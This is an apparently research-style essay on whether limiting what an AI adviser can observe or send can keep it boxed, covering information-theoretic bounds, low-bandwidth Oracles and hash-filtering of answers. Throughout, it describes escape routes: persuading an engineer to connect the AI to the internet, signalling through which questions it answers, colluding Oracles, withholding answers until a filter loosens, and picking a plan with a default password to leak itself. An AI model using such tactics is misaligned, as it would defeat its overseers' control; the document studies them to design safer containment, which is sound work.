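Input boxing is a proposal to restrict what an AI adviser can find out about its surroundings, whereas low-bandwidth designs restrict what it can send. Input boxing is attractive because the limit might hold however intelligent the system is.

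In this argument, the AI's information is a stock equal to what it started with, plus what it has gathered since, minus what it has used. Each result it might want to cause in the outside world requires some minimum amount of information. If the stock always stays below the minimum for the easiest way of escaping, the AI can't escape, even if it draws every possible conclusion from what it knows. The link between information and control comes from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem.

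A limit on information can constrain any controller. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, Pacelli and Theodorou (2026) calculate a minimum average cost for controllers that rely on noisy sensors, where the cost might measure how far a vehicle strays from its course. They compare the real controller with an imaginary one whose sensor readings are unrelated to the state of the system. The difference between them limits how much the readings can lower the cost, and the resulting bound applies to a controller "regardless of its computational sophistication".

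When the sensors provide no information, however, the bound equals the cost of the best fixed sequence of actions. A controller without sensors can still do as well as that sequence.

The amount of information a sensor provides also depends on what the controller does. A good controller keeps the system close to its target, so the sensor's readings carry less information. Pacelli and Theodorou use this to improve on earlier methods, which measured the sensor's information on an uncontrolled system. In a simple test problem with moderate sensor noise, their bound reached more than 80% of the lowest achievable cost, which is known exactly for that problem. In a simulated car-tracking problem, their bound was informative at every noise level, whereas a bound based on the uncontrolled system was uninformative.

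Input boxing faces the same complication. A question-and-answer link may reveal little to a system that answers and waits, but much more to one that words its answers to draw out useful replies. The limit on information has to hold for every policy the AI might follow. It also has to cover everything the AI's hardware can pick up, which for a cheap camera might include vibrations from nearby voices.

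The baseline, B, causes a more basic difficulty. The theorem implies that a controller needs at least ΔH − B bits of information to reduce entropy by ΔH. If B is at least ΔH, the requirement is zero, so every AI meets it. This is true of the adviser that gets the technician to set the dial to 5, and of one that asks an engineer to connect it to the internet. The second adviser doesn't need to know how the building's network works, because the engineer does. Supporters of input boxing argue that the amount of information required depends only on the AI's surroundings, not on its abilities. That may be right, but the surroundings include everyone who reads its messages. Input boxing could therefore only work if combined with some restriction on what the AI can ask for or what its readers can do.

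Even when the baseline is zero, too little information makes success less likely but not impossible. The technician who can't see the dial and has no advice still gets it to 0 one time in eight. If an AI needs a door code and is missing 10 bits of it, a single guess is right one time in 1,024, and repeated guessing takes about 500 attempts on average. The theorem limits how far uncertainty falls on average over many cases, but an AI trying to escape needs to succeed only once.

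Under the proposal, what the AI learned in training counts as part of its information. But the theorem's information term, I(X;M), leaves out most of this knowledge because it measures only how much the message varies with the state of the world. Suppose an adviser has learned in training that dials of this kind usually slip to 4. It can send "turn it back by four" after every jolt without observing anything, and the machine will work half the time even though I(X;M) is zero.

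The theorem's baseline assumes the best possible choice of fixed message. An adviser with no information about its surroundings, in the theorem's sense, could therefore still know everything about engineering, common software and human psychology, and use all of it to choose that message.

To measure such knowledge in bits, we have to treat the rules of the world as uncertain too. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) does this for an agent that earns rewards for visiting certain states. If the world has n states and the agent has m actions, and every way those actions might work is equally likely beforehand, then the best policy contains n log₂ m bits of information about how they actually work. The result doesn't cover how an agent stores that information. For a world with as many states and actions as the dial has positions and turns, this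 is 24 bits. An agent can learn these bits once and use them after every jolt, but it needs 3 new bits after each jolt to know where the dial is.

The size of a trained model is a poor guide to how much of this kind of information it contains. A 10-gigabyte file can hold up to 80 billion bits, so a limit based on file size is far too high to rule out any plan worth worrying about. One idea for lowering the limit is to compress an AI to the shortest program that can still learn, which would leave little room for facts about the world. Its developers would then have to teach it whatever its job requires, and an adviser on repairing machines needs a lot of information about machines and the people who repair them.

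Another problem with treating information as something the AI uses up is that some information can be reused. A password works just as well the second time, and so does a weakness in a popular program. Information can be lost in the technician's case, because the old reading may give no information about the dial's new position once the technician has turned it.

Another version of the proposal would give the AI only old data, such as data from at least 24 hours ago. How much information about the present this removes depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. If a valve has a 10% chance of switching position each day, a day-old reading carries 0.53 bits about its present position and a week-old reading carries 0.03 bits. By contrast, a week-old floor plan of the building is almost as good as a new one.

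## Limits on reaching a goal, as opposed to reducing entropy

Entropy reduction does not depend on which outcome becomes certain. If a dam operator follows any order, "open the gate" and "shut the gate" reduce entropy equally, even if one of them floods the town below. The sender needs no information about the gate to give either order.

Choosing between the two orders takes one bit, but their results can differ in value by any amount. Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity depend only on probabilities. If the town grows from a hundred people to a hundred thousand, a flood becomes about a thousand times worse, but none of the probabilities changes. A limit in bits can therefore limit harm only if it is combined with some figure for what is at stake.

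Knowledge of how the world works is equally neutral between goals. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* shows that the best policy contains the same amount of information about the environment for any reward function that isn't constant. In that model, an agent that has worked out how to protect the dam knows exactly as much about the environment as one that has worked out how to destroy it.

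A limit on reaching goals must be defined in terms of those goals. It could bound how many different goals a controller can achieve, how much value the controller gains on average, or how closely outcomes match a target.

### How much one bit of observation can unlock

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectured that a controller can gain at most one bit of optimisation by observing one more bit about its surroundings. This resembles the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, but Wentworth measures optimisation differently, as the amount of choice the controller has over the outcome.

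His model has four quantities:

- G, the goal: a long string of fair coin tosses that tells the controller what to bring about.
- O, the controller's observation of the world, which is independent of G.
- A, the action, which can depend on both G and O.
- Y, the outcome, which depends on A and O.

The number of bits of optimisation is the largest value of I(G;Y) over all ways of choosing A from G and O. In other words, it is how much an onlooker who sees only the outcome could learn about the controller's instructions. If the controller can't see O, the largest value is the ordinary channel capacity from A to Y. Write C_blind for this and C_sighted for the value when the controller does see O. The conjecture was that

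C_sighted − C_blind ≤ H(O).

The limit holds for the valve that a controller can switch or leave alone. Let O be the valve's current position, equally likely to be open or shut, and let G be the position it should end up in. A controller that can't observe O has no influence over the result, while one that can observe O can always put the valve in position G. One bit of information about O therefore adds one bit of optimisation.

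Wentworth's counterexample is a channel that can carry a million bits but has a password, which is a random string of 50 bits. The action consists of a guess at the password and a message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and zero otherwise. A controller that can't see the password guesses right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. A controller that sees the password has a capacity of a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds a million bits of optimisation, and would add a billion if the channel could carry a billion.

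A single bit of observation can also add a lot of capacity. Suppose a message is a million binary digits long and gets through only if its last digit matches a coin toss. A controller that can't see the coin loses half its messages, which leaves it with about 500,000 bits. If it can see the coin, it can set the last digit correctly and use the other 999,999 as it likes, so one bit of observation roughly doubles its capacity. The blogger dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, sums up the answer to Wentworth's question as "arbitrarily many".

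There is still a ceiling, because a blind controller can guess what it would have seen. If O consists of n fair coin tosses, then

C_sighted ≤ 2ⁿ (C_blind + n).

This is because the blind controller can pick one of the 2ⁿ possible observations at random and act as if it had seen it. The guess is right once in 2ⁿ times, and the controller then does as well as the sighted one. The extra n inside the bracket is there because an onlooker doesn't know which guesses were right. For one bit, the ceiling is twice the blind capacity, plus 2 bits, but for a 50-bit password it is too high to matter.

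This does not contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. The outcome is almost certain to be zero without the password, and certain to be the intended message when someone has the password and a particular message to send. Either way, hardly any uncertainty about the outcome remains, so a measure based on entropy is nearly the same whether someone is locked out or has full control.

### Whether the lock counts as cheating

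One reply to the password example is that most of the optimisation went into building the million-bit channel, which the 50-bit password only unlocks. Similarly, flipping a switch to start a factory selects one of two outcomes, but most of the optimisation went into building the factory.

The second part of the reply is that a password is useless to anyone who doesn't know what it opens. A thief who steals the richest player's account in an online game can do little with it without knowing how the game works. Writing out everything the thief has to know about the rules may well take more bits than the number of bits of optimisation the password seemed to unlock.

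This is a fair account of where the optimisation came from, but it doesn't show that the conjecture limits controllers. People rarely need the rules written out in full. It takes only a few words to name the catalyst that makes it practical to produce ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and if the chemical industry exists, that knowledge is enough to change how much food a country can grow. Counting all the information that a controller's policy shares with the entire world, controller included, doesn't help either. The policy is then part of the world, so the mutual information equals the policy's own entropy, whatever the policy achieves.

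A more promising objection is that locks are rare. In most physical systems, a short and exact sequence of actions doesn't set off an enormous and precisely chosen effect. This may be true of nature, but an adviser's surroundings include bank accounts, control rooms and chains of command, which people designed so that a short message from the right person would have a large effect. The adviser doesn't have to build any of them. Which of these systems its recipient can operate is a better guide to what an adviser could do with a few bits than how many bits it took to create them.

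### Why the theorem becomes trivial for expected utility

The obvious way to extend the Touchette–Lloyd theorem to goals is to replace entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcome. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, lists as an open question whether achieving a given expected utility requires a policy's actions to contain some minimum amount of information about the state of the world.

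Copying the theorem directly gives

E[U(Y)] − E[U(X)] ≤ B_U + I(X;A),

where U is the utility of a state and B_U is the largest gain in expected utility that any fixed action achieves over all starting distributions. The inequality is true but useless, because it stays true without the information term.

This is because expected utility is an average. Each combination of a starting state and an action has an expected gain, and a controller's overall gain is the average over the combinations it produces, so it can't exceed the largest of those gains. If we can choose the starting state, a blind controller can achieve the largest gain too, because we can start it in the state from the best combination and have it always take the matching action.

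In the dial example, the machine works only when the eight-position dial is at 0. A working machine is worth 1 and a broken one 0. If the dial is certain to start at 3, a technician who can't see it can gain 1 by turning it back three positions. A technician who can see the dial can't gain more than 1, wherever it starts. In the password example, the baseline likewise includes the case where the password happens to be the one a blind controller always types.

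This problem doesn't arise for entropy, because the entropy of a mixture is more than the average entropy of its parts. When the dial is equally likely to be in any position, its entropy is 3 bits, but once a controller has seen the position, the entropy is zero. The difference is exactly the information the controller has, and the information term in the original theorem accounts for it. The expected utility of a mixture equals the average expected utility of its parts, so there is no difference for an information term to account for.

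We get a better result by keeping the starting distribution fixed. Let V be the expected value that an informed controller achieves, V_blind the most that any blind controller achieves from the same starting distribution, and R the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes. Then

V − V_blind ≤ 0.59 × R × √I(X;A),

with the information in bits. To prove this, compare the controller with one that takes the same actions equally often but regardless of the state. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates KL divergence to differences in probability, limits how far apart the two can be. Above 2.9 bits the bound exceeds R and excludes nothing.

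The square root makes small amounts of information surprisingly valuable. Suppose the controller has to guess which of two equally likely states is real. Being right 56% of the time instead of 50% takes only a hundredth of a bit. If a right guess is worth a billion pounds more than a wrong one, that hundredth of a bit is worth about £59 million.

### Progress towards a goal distribution

An August 2026 version of the theorem describes the goal as a probability distribution q over outcomes and measures how far the actual distribution is from q. The goal can put all its probability on one outcome, such as a working machine, or spread it over several. For example, a good poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing. Scoring players by entropy reduction would favor the predictable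 one.

If a controller produces outcomes with the distribution p, its loss is the KL divergence

L = D(q‖p).

When the goal is a single outcome, this loss equals log₂(1/P), where P is the probability of that outcome, so reducing the loss by one bit doubles the chance of success. A controller that succeeds one time in eight has a loss of 3 bits, one that succeeds half the time has a loss of 1 bit, and one that always succeeds has a loss of zero.

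Let L₀ be the smallest loss that any blind controller can achieve from the actual starting distribution. Theorem 1 then has the form

L₀ − L ≤ I(X;A) + c√L.

The left-hand side is the progress the controller makes beyond what is possible without information. The last term is a correction that disappears when the controller matches its goal exactly. The constant c depends on the starting distribution. If everything is measured in bits, c = 0.59 log₂(1/p_min) + 1.25 is large enough, where p_min is the probability of the rarest starting state.

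The proof uses a blind copy of the controller, which takes each action just as often but regardless of the state. Let p̄ be the distribution of outcomes that the copy produces. Its loss is at least L₀, so the controller's progress is at most the difference between the two losses, which is

D(q‖p̄) − D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log₂(p(y)/p̄(y)).

If the controller matches its goal exactly, q equals p and the sum is D(p‖p̄). By the data-processing inequality, this can't exceed I(X;A), because the controller differs from its copy only in that its actions depend on the state. If the controller misses its goal, the sum weights the outcomes slightly differently, and the correction term accounts for the difference.

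The new baseline is easier to use than the old one. It requires no search over starting distributions, and it counts a blind action only if the action helps to reach the goal. When the goal is a single outcome, L₀ is log₂(1/P), where P is the success probability of the fixed action that succeeds most often. When the goal is a mixture of outcomes, an iterative procedure approximates L₀, as long as each outcome in the goal has at least one action that can produce it. The procedure starts with every action equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that produce the outcomes that the current mix of actions produces too rarely. With m actions, the result after k rounds is within (log₂ m)/k bits of L₀.

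The theorem also covers cases where the recipient can see some information S without help. L₀ is then the smallest loss achievable using S alone, and the information term becomes I(X;A|S).

### An umbrella and six faults

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone has to run an errand. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. They succeed if they go out with an umbrella when it's raining or without one when it isn't. How much must they know about the weather to succeed 99% of the time?

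The original theorem gives no useful bound here. The weather has 1 bit of entropy. Always staying at home guarantees failure, so this fixed action removes the full bit and the open-loop baseline is 1 bit. The person who succeeds 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits. The theorem therefore implies only that they have at least −0.08 bits of information, which is true of everybody.

In the new version, staying at home doesn't help, because it never achieves the goal. Without information about the weather, nobody can succeed more than half the time, so L₀ is 1 bit. The person's own loss is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.01 bits, and the correction term is 0.22 bits, so they need at least 0.76 bits of information about the weather. An exact calculation gives a minimum of 0.92 bits, so the theorem's bound is about 83% of the true requirement.

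In one case with no correction term, an online service fails in one of six equally likely ways. Of the five possible repairs, one fixes two of the faults, and each of the others fixes a different one of the remaining four. An engineer always chooses the right repair, so the service always recovers.

The engineer removes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of entropy, but the original theorem's baseline is 2.32 bits, so the theorem shows only that the engineer has at least 0.26 bits of information. The baseline comes from a repair that fixes only one fault. If that fault never occurs and the other five are equally likely, the repair always fails, which makes the outcome certain. In the new version, the best fixed repair works a third of the time, so L₀ is log₂ 3 and the engineer must have at least 1.58 bits, compared with a true figure of 2.25 bits.

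In both examples the original baseline is high because of actions that reliably fail. An adviser can also produce reliable failure, and if that is the concern, the calculation should treat failure as the goal. The dam, for example, has one baseline for keeping the town dry and a different one for flooding it.

The new version doesn't solve the problem of capable recipients. Suppose an adviser has to label photographs of cats and dogs. It can tell a clerk to write "cat", to write "dog", or to copy the existing label, which is right 99% of the time. If it always tells the clerk to copy, it gets 99% of the labels right without looking at the photographs, and L₀ is 0.01 bits. Whenever a fixed message can get the recipient to do nearly the whole job, L₀ is close to zero and limiting the adviser's information hardly limits its progress.

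### How little information is enough

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the information a controller needs, but the controller may have more information than it needs to get the same result. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, treat the question as a trade-off between value and information. In the simplest case, one looks for the policy with the smallest I(X;A) among all those that achieve a given expected value. Rate-distortion theory deals with the same kind of problem in compression, such as finding the fewest bits that can encode a picture while keeping distortion below a certain level.

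The machine with eight equally likely faults shows how the trade-off works. For the machine to work with probability P, where P is at least 1/8, the technician's choice needs at least

3 − h(P) − (1 − P) log₂ 7

bits of information about the fault, where h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. An adviser reaches this minimum by naming the right module with probability P and otherwise naming one of the other seven at random.

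| Chance that the machine works | Progress, L₀ − L (bits) | Information that Theorem 1 guarantees (bits) | Least information needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3/4 | 2.58 | 0.64 | 1.49 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 2.99 | 2.62 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The third row shows why Theorem 1 needs its correction term. The chance of success rises from one in eight to one in two, which is 2 bits of progress, but the technician needs only 0.60 bits of information, so the theorem would be false without the correction. The correction also means that the theorem is useful only for controllers that succeed most of the time, so it is better suited to showing that a reliable controller must be well informed than to limiting what a poorly informed one can do.

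If the technician's choice carries 1 bit of information about the fault, Theorem 1 limits the chance of success to about 80%, and the exact limit is 63%. Yet the adviser that could only say whether the fault was in modules 1–4 also sent 1 bit, and it got the machine working just 25% of the time. An adviser can get close to 63% only by pooling its bits, which means sending a single long message about a large batch of machines, with an average of 1 bit for each. Tishby and Polani similarly expect their own results to be tight only over very long runs or when many decisions share the same supply of information. Limiting an adviser to separate short answers is therefore stricter than allowing it the same total number of bits in one long answer.

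The minimum also depends on which facts matter to the result. Tishby and Polani distinguish valuable information, which affects the reward an agent can earn, from information the agent can ignore without losing reward. They contrast the amount of valuable information, measured in bits, with what the decision theorist Ronald Howard in 1966 called the value of information. Howard's term means how much knowing a certain fact improves a decision, which could be measured in money. The position of the dam's gate is one bit whether the gate protects an empty field or a town, but knowing it is worth far more when it protects a town.

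In a few special cases the two measures rise together. In Kelly gambling, for example, a gambler bets on a long series of races and divides all their money among the horses in proportion to each horse's chance of winning. Each bit of information about the winner then gives the gambler, on average, one extra doubling of their money. All the information is valuable here, but Tishby and Polani stress that this isn't true in general. An adviser could send a technician thousands of accurate bits about the colour and serial numbers of the modules without making a repair any more likely.

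One approach to tasks with many steps adds up the information each step requires, just as reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. The total includes the information the agent needs to choose its actions and the information the environment supplies in response. An algorithm finds the best balance between total reward and total information, and it has been demonstrated on small grid worlds. An agent with limited capacity may do best with a slightly longer route that needs fewer careful decisions.

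All these results assume the controller knows its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a system that has only a stand-in for the true reward function and does whatever scores best on the stand-in. The system can achieve a high true reward on average only if the mutual information between the stand-in and the true reward is above some minimum. This minimum grows with the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the reward achieved (on a scale from 0 to 1) and one with a lower reference probability. The bound limits how much good a system can do with little information about what people want, but not how much harm it can do, since an adviser that knows nothing about the town can still get the operator of the dam to open the gate.

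## What a limit on the number of possible answers guarantees

An adviser can get the dam's gate opened only if at least one of its permitted answers would lead the operator to open it. Suppose there are N permitted answers, and one picked at random would cause a flood with probability r. The adviser then can't raise the probability of a flood above N × r by choosing its answer, whatever its information or goals. If N is 1,024 and r is one in a million, that probability is at most about one in a thousand.

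Unlike the limits on entropy, this limit is about a single event, so it applies directly to the outcome people want to prevent. It also doesn't change if someone describes the other outcomes in more or less detail.

### Replacing a maximum with a sum

Let T be the event in question and x the state of the world, which has probability p(x). Let t(m,x) be the probability that T happens if the recipient gets message m when the world is in state x. This covers everything that happens after the message leaves the adviser, including how the recipient reads it and what they do. If the adviser always sends m, then T has probability

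P(m) = Σₓ p(x) t(m,x).

The most dangerous adviser knows x exactly and always sends the message that makes T most likely. It causes T with probability

P* = Σₓ p(x) maxₘ t(m,x).

The largest of several non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum, so

P* ≤ Σₓ p(x) Σₘ t(m,x) = Σₘ P(m).

A message picked at random causes T with probability r = (1/N) Σₘ P(m), so P* ≤ N × r. Since r is at most the largest P(m), P* is also at most N times the probability of T under the fixed message most likely to cause it.

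Comparing with a random message never gives a weaker limit than comparing with the best fixed message, and it can give a much stronger one. Suppose one of the 1,024 answers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a flood and the others have none. A random answer then carries a risk of about one in a million. Multiplied by 1,024, that again limits the adviser to one in a thousand. Multiplying the risk of the riskiest fixed answer by 1,024 gives a figure above 1, which rules nothing out. The limit depends on the total risk of all the answers on the list, so adding harmless answers doesn't weaken it, even though it raises N.

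The bound is exact when each state of the world has at most one message that causes T. This holds for the technician who can't see the eight-position dial, because only one of the eight turns brings it to 0. A random turn works one time in eight. Two possible messages raise the chance to one in four, and four raise it to one in two. For the machine with eight faults, a yes/no answer likewise gives at most a 25% chance of a repair, compared with the 63% that 1 bit of mutual information allows.

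The proof works for any quantity that can't be negative, such as the cost of flood damage. If a random answer causes £5 of damage on average, an adviser choosing from 1,024 answers causes at most £5,120 on average. This limit reflects how much is at stake because the baseline is in pounds. But it excludes little when the baseline is high. An event that follows a random answer half the time can become certain when the adviser has only two answers to choose from.

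### The same bound for guessing secrets

Computer scientists who study quantitative information flow measure how much a program's visible output reveals about a secret input. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Geoffrey Smith (2009) bases the measure on the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. He calls this chance the vulnerability, V, and converts it into bits as log₂(1/V), the min-entropy. The leakage is the number of bits by which the min-entropy falls when the attacker sees the output.

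An output with N possible values can multiply the vulnerability by at most N, so the leakage is at most log₂ N bits. This is the factor-of-N bound, where the secret is the state of the world, the output is the adviser's message, and the event T is a correct guess. Smith proves that the leakage is exactly log₂ N if the program is deterministic and all values of the secret are equally likely. For example, a program that reveals the last five digits of a random 32-digit binary number raises the chance of guessing the number from 1 in 2³² to 1 in 2²⁷.

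A lemma in *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) gives the upper limit for any starting distribution. Even if guessers have information of their own, a message with N possible values multiplies their chance of success by no more than N. For example, a technician who has already narrowed the fault to two modules has a one in two chance of choosing the right one, and a yes/no answer is enough to make the repair certain.

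A limit on mutual information does not provide this guarantee. Smith compares two programs that process a random secret number, here 80 binary digits long. The first reveals the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the last 11 digits. The first leaks slightly less by mutual information, 10.2 bits compared with 11, but it gives an attacker the entire secret one time in eight. The second leaves them a chance of about one in 6 × 10²⁰ of guessing it. The first program has more than 2⁷⁷ possible outputs, while the second has 2,048. So a 10-bit limit on what an adviser can send limits its influence on a rare event only if it means that there are 1,024 possible messages, rather than an average of 10 bits per message.

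Noise also affects the two measures differently. If a recipient misreads a yes/no answer 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, but the factor falls only from 2 to 1.8. The factor comes from a formula for noisy channels in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014). For each message the recipient might read, the formula takes the highest probability with which any sent message produces it. It then adds up these probabilities, which here gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

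Alvim and colleagues also consider attackers who gain from guessing part of the secret, coming close to it, or getting it right within several tries. An earlier result, which they call the Miracle Theorem, shows that the same factor limits the expected gain in all these cases, as long as gains are never negative.

The same factor of increase can be trivial or disastrous, depending on the starting probability. In one of their examples, a database holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program reveals the password of one user chosen at random. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one user's password, when the attacker can choose which user, rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances increase by a factor of 1,024, so they also study the difference between the two probabilities,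 which better reflects what an attack is worth to the attacker.

The bound applies to the risk before the answer arrives. A password checker has only two outputs, but "correct" confirms the whole password to whoever entered it. Similarly, if an adviser's choice carries an overall risk of one in a thousand, an answer it rarely sends may carry a much higher risk. The lemma in *Fuzzy Extractors* limits the recipient's chance of getting an answer whose own risk is 1% or more to at most about one in ten.

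### Optimization power and the password

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure how strongly something steers the world. He ranks all possible outcomes by preference and finds the proportion that are at least as good as the one achieved. A smaller proportion means more optimization power, which in bits is log₂ of 1 over the proportion. An outcome in the best millionth of all possibilities represents about 20 bits.

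If the baseline is the range of outcomes that random answers produce, an adviser with N possible answers can reliably exert at most log₂ N bits of control. It may exceed this by luck, but the chance of reaching k bits or more is at most N/2ᵏ. In the example of 1,024 answers, the choice of answer supplies 10 bits. A one-in-a-million event requires about 20, so the adviser's chance of bringing it about is at most about one in a thousand.

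Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If nobody knows how the switch is set and both settings are equally likely, forcing it into one position takes only one bit. One reader objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so the measure doesn't distinguish them from intelligence. Yudkowsky agreed that bits in a single domain aren't the same as intelligence. The objection implies that a few bits from an adviser have a much larger effect when the recipient is powerful.

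The factor bound can also be based on what the adviser observes. An adviser whose observation has K possible values never needs more than K different messages, so it can make an event at most K times as likely as the best fixed message would. The password example obeys this version of the bound, although it disproves Wentworth's conjecture. If the goal is to get one particular million-digit message through the channel, a controller that can't see the 50-bit password succeeds one time in 2⁵⁰, and one that can see it always succeeds. Seeing the password therefore raises the chance of success by a factor of exactly 2⁵⁰, the most the bound allows. The same factor applies to every other message the controller might want to send. Channel capacity rises by a million bits because it measures how many of these messages the controller can choose between.

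### What has to be true of the list

The designers must fix the list of answers before the adviser chooses from it. If the adviser instead draws up four plans and a manager picks one at random, all four may contain the same flaw. There are only four answers, but r is high because the adviser has already selected them from a vast number of possible plans.

The designers also need to know the risk of every answer, or at least the total. Suppose one of 1,024 answers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the rest are harmless. A designer who checks 100 answers at random has about a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one. Sending random answers and waiting for accidents is also impractical, because it takes about three million accident-free trials to be 95% sure that the risk is below one in a million.

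In any such trial, the recipient has to believe that the random message is the adviser's real answer. An operator who knows that "open the gate" came from a random-number generator will leave the gate shut, so the trial would underestimate the risk. A trial with a careful human adviser can't replace one with random messages. If the human would give a certain answer only once in a million consultations, an AI that gives it every time can raise the risk from that answer by a factor of a million.

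N has to count every difference that the recipient can notice. An adviser that can say yes, say no or stay silent has three possible messages. If it can choose which second of the next minute to answer in, it has 121. In the discussion of a 2024 proposal for controlling an untrusted AI, one commenter observed that an AI can send one bit per question just by choosing which questions to answer, even if all its answers are safe. The recipient can remove differences in timing by having every answer delivered after a set delay, but silence still counts as a possible message.

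Ten yes/no answers can form 1,024 sequences, so they give the adviser the same factor as one answer from a list of 1,024. The baseline is then the risk when all ten answers are random, where later questions may depend on earlier answers. After twenty answers the factor is 1,048,576, so the guarantee no longer limits the adviser when the baseline is one in a million.

The way the recipient asks questions can slow this growth. Smith contrasts guessing a password with a binary search, where each answer reveals whether the secret is above or below some value. By his measure, each answer leaks 1 bit in both cases, but k answers distinguish only k + 1 possibilities when guessing and up to 2ᵏ when searching. A technician could ask about one module at a time and stop at the first "yes". Ten such questions allow only 11 sequences of answers, even if the adviser lies, so the factor is 11 instead of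 1,024.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the low-bandwidth Oracle. Its worst-case assumptions are that the AI may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one possible output would eventually lead to its release. An intelligent system would always choose that output, so the list of permitted answers must contain only answers that the designers believe to be safe.

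If all the answers have zero risk, the total is zero and the length of the list doesn't matter. The factor bound is useful when the designers can say only that the risks are very small. Armstrong and O'Rourke call it "highly unlikely" that a bare yes or no would lead to an Oracle's release, and under the bound, choosing between the two answers at most doubles the risk of picking one at random.

They also require the Oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. Two Oracles can create the same problem. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each chooses from 32 individually safe answers, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, so each Oracle could supply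 half of a dangerous message. The proposed remedy is to check the first half of the answer, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before running the second. This removes the incentive to collude, but the factor remains 1,024 because the bound depends on the number of possible combined answers, whatever the Oracles' incentives.

The Oracle needs a goal as well as a list of possible answers. If it must name the company whose shares will do best next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward that falls evenly from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. But investors may buy shares in whichever company the Oracle names. Suppose a hundred companies have equal prospects, and naming one raises its chance of doing best from 1% to 50%. The Oracle can then make any company 50 times as likely to do best, which is well within the factor of 100 that a list of a hundred answers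 allows.

They therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. To define this precisely, they include a blank answer in the list and ask whether the best answer would be the same if the Oracle had said nothing. The worst questions let the Oracle make an unlikely result likely just by predicting it.

### Choosing between answers that all pass a test

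A fixed list doesn't help with a problem such as designing a protein, where the recipient needs the AI to come up with the answer. The recipient may be able to test a design, but many designs might pass, and an untrustworthy AI could choose one that also serves its own purposes. Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes a way to remove most of this choice.

Let S be the number of acceptable answers and D the number of those that are dangerous. The recipient picks a random hash function, a rule that assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only answers assigned 0. Each answer has a 1 in m chance of surviving, so the expected number of acceptable answers that survive is S/m. The chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most D/m, and the chance that no acceptable answer survives is less than m/S. The recipient should therefore choose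 m much larger than D but smaller than S.

Suppose a thousand out of 10¹⁵ acceptable designs are dangerous, and m is a billion. About a million acceptable designs pass the filter, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a million. The factor bound gives the same figure, because a random acceptable design has a one in 10¹² chance of being dangerous and the AI has a million to choose from. In effect, the filter determines which answers are on the list, although the AI has to find them.

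If m is nearly as large as S, only about one acceptable answer is left, so the AI has almost no choice. Fischer notes that this comes close to quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the best one.

But the recipient doesn't know S or D, so can't be sure which m to use. If no answer arrives, the recipient may be tempted to lower m and try again. An AI could exploit this by withholding answers until m is low enough for a dangerous design to survive. In the example, the guarantee no longer holds by the time m falls to a thousand. Fischer suggests comparing the results of different AIs to detect such withholding, but acknowledges that they might all adopt the same strategy.

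The writer Gwern objected that one bit in the right place may be enough. He imagined asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer that involves a database. Two respectable database products would do the job, but users of one often leave its default password in place, which would let outsiders copy the AI from the backups. The AI would only have to choose that product, and the plan would not look suspicious. Another commenter replied, and Fischer agreed, that choosing between two surviving plans does not let the AI choose which detail to change. They are right about the count. If a plan involves a thousand yes/no decisions and the AI may reverse at most one, it is choosing among 1,001 plans, which takes about 10 bits.

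Gwern's more serious objection was that the baseline risk is already high, because most plans have security holes unless somebody has worked hard to close them. If half of all acceptable plans would leak the AI, choosing the worse of two random plans raises the chance of a leak from one half to three quarters. Fischer accepted that his method suits only goals that most acceptable answers achieve without such side effects, and he considers it a last resort. He thought ordinary precautions, such as keeping the AI's computer off the internet, would prevent the leak in Gwern's example. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway.

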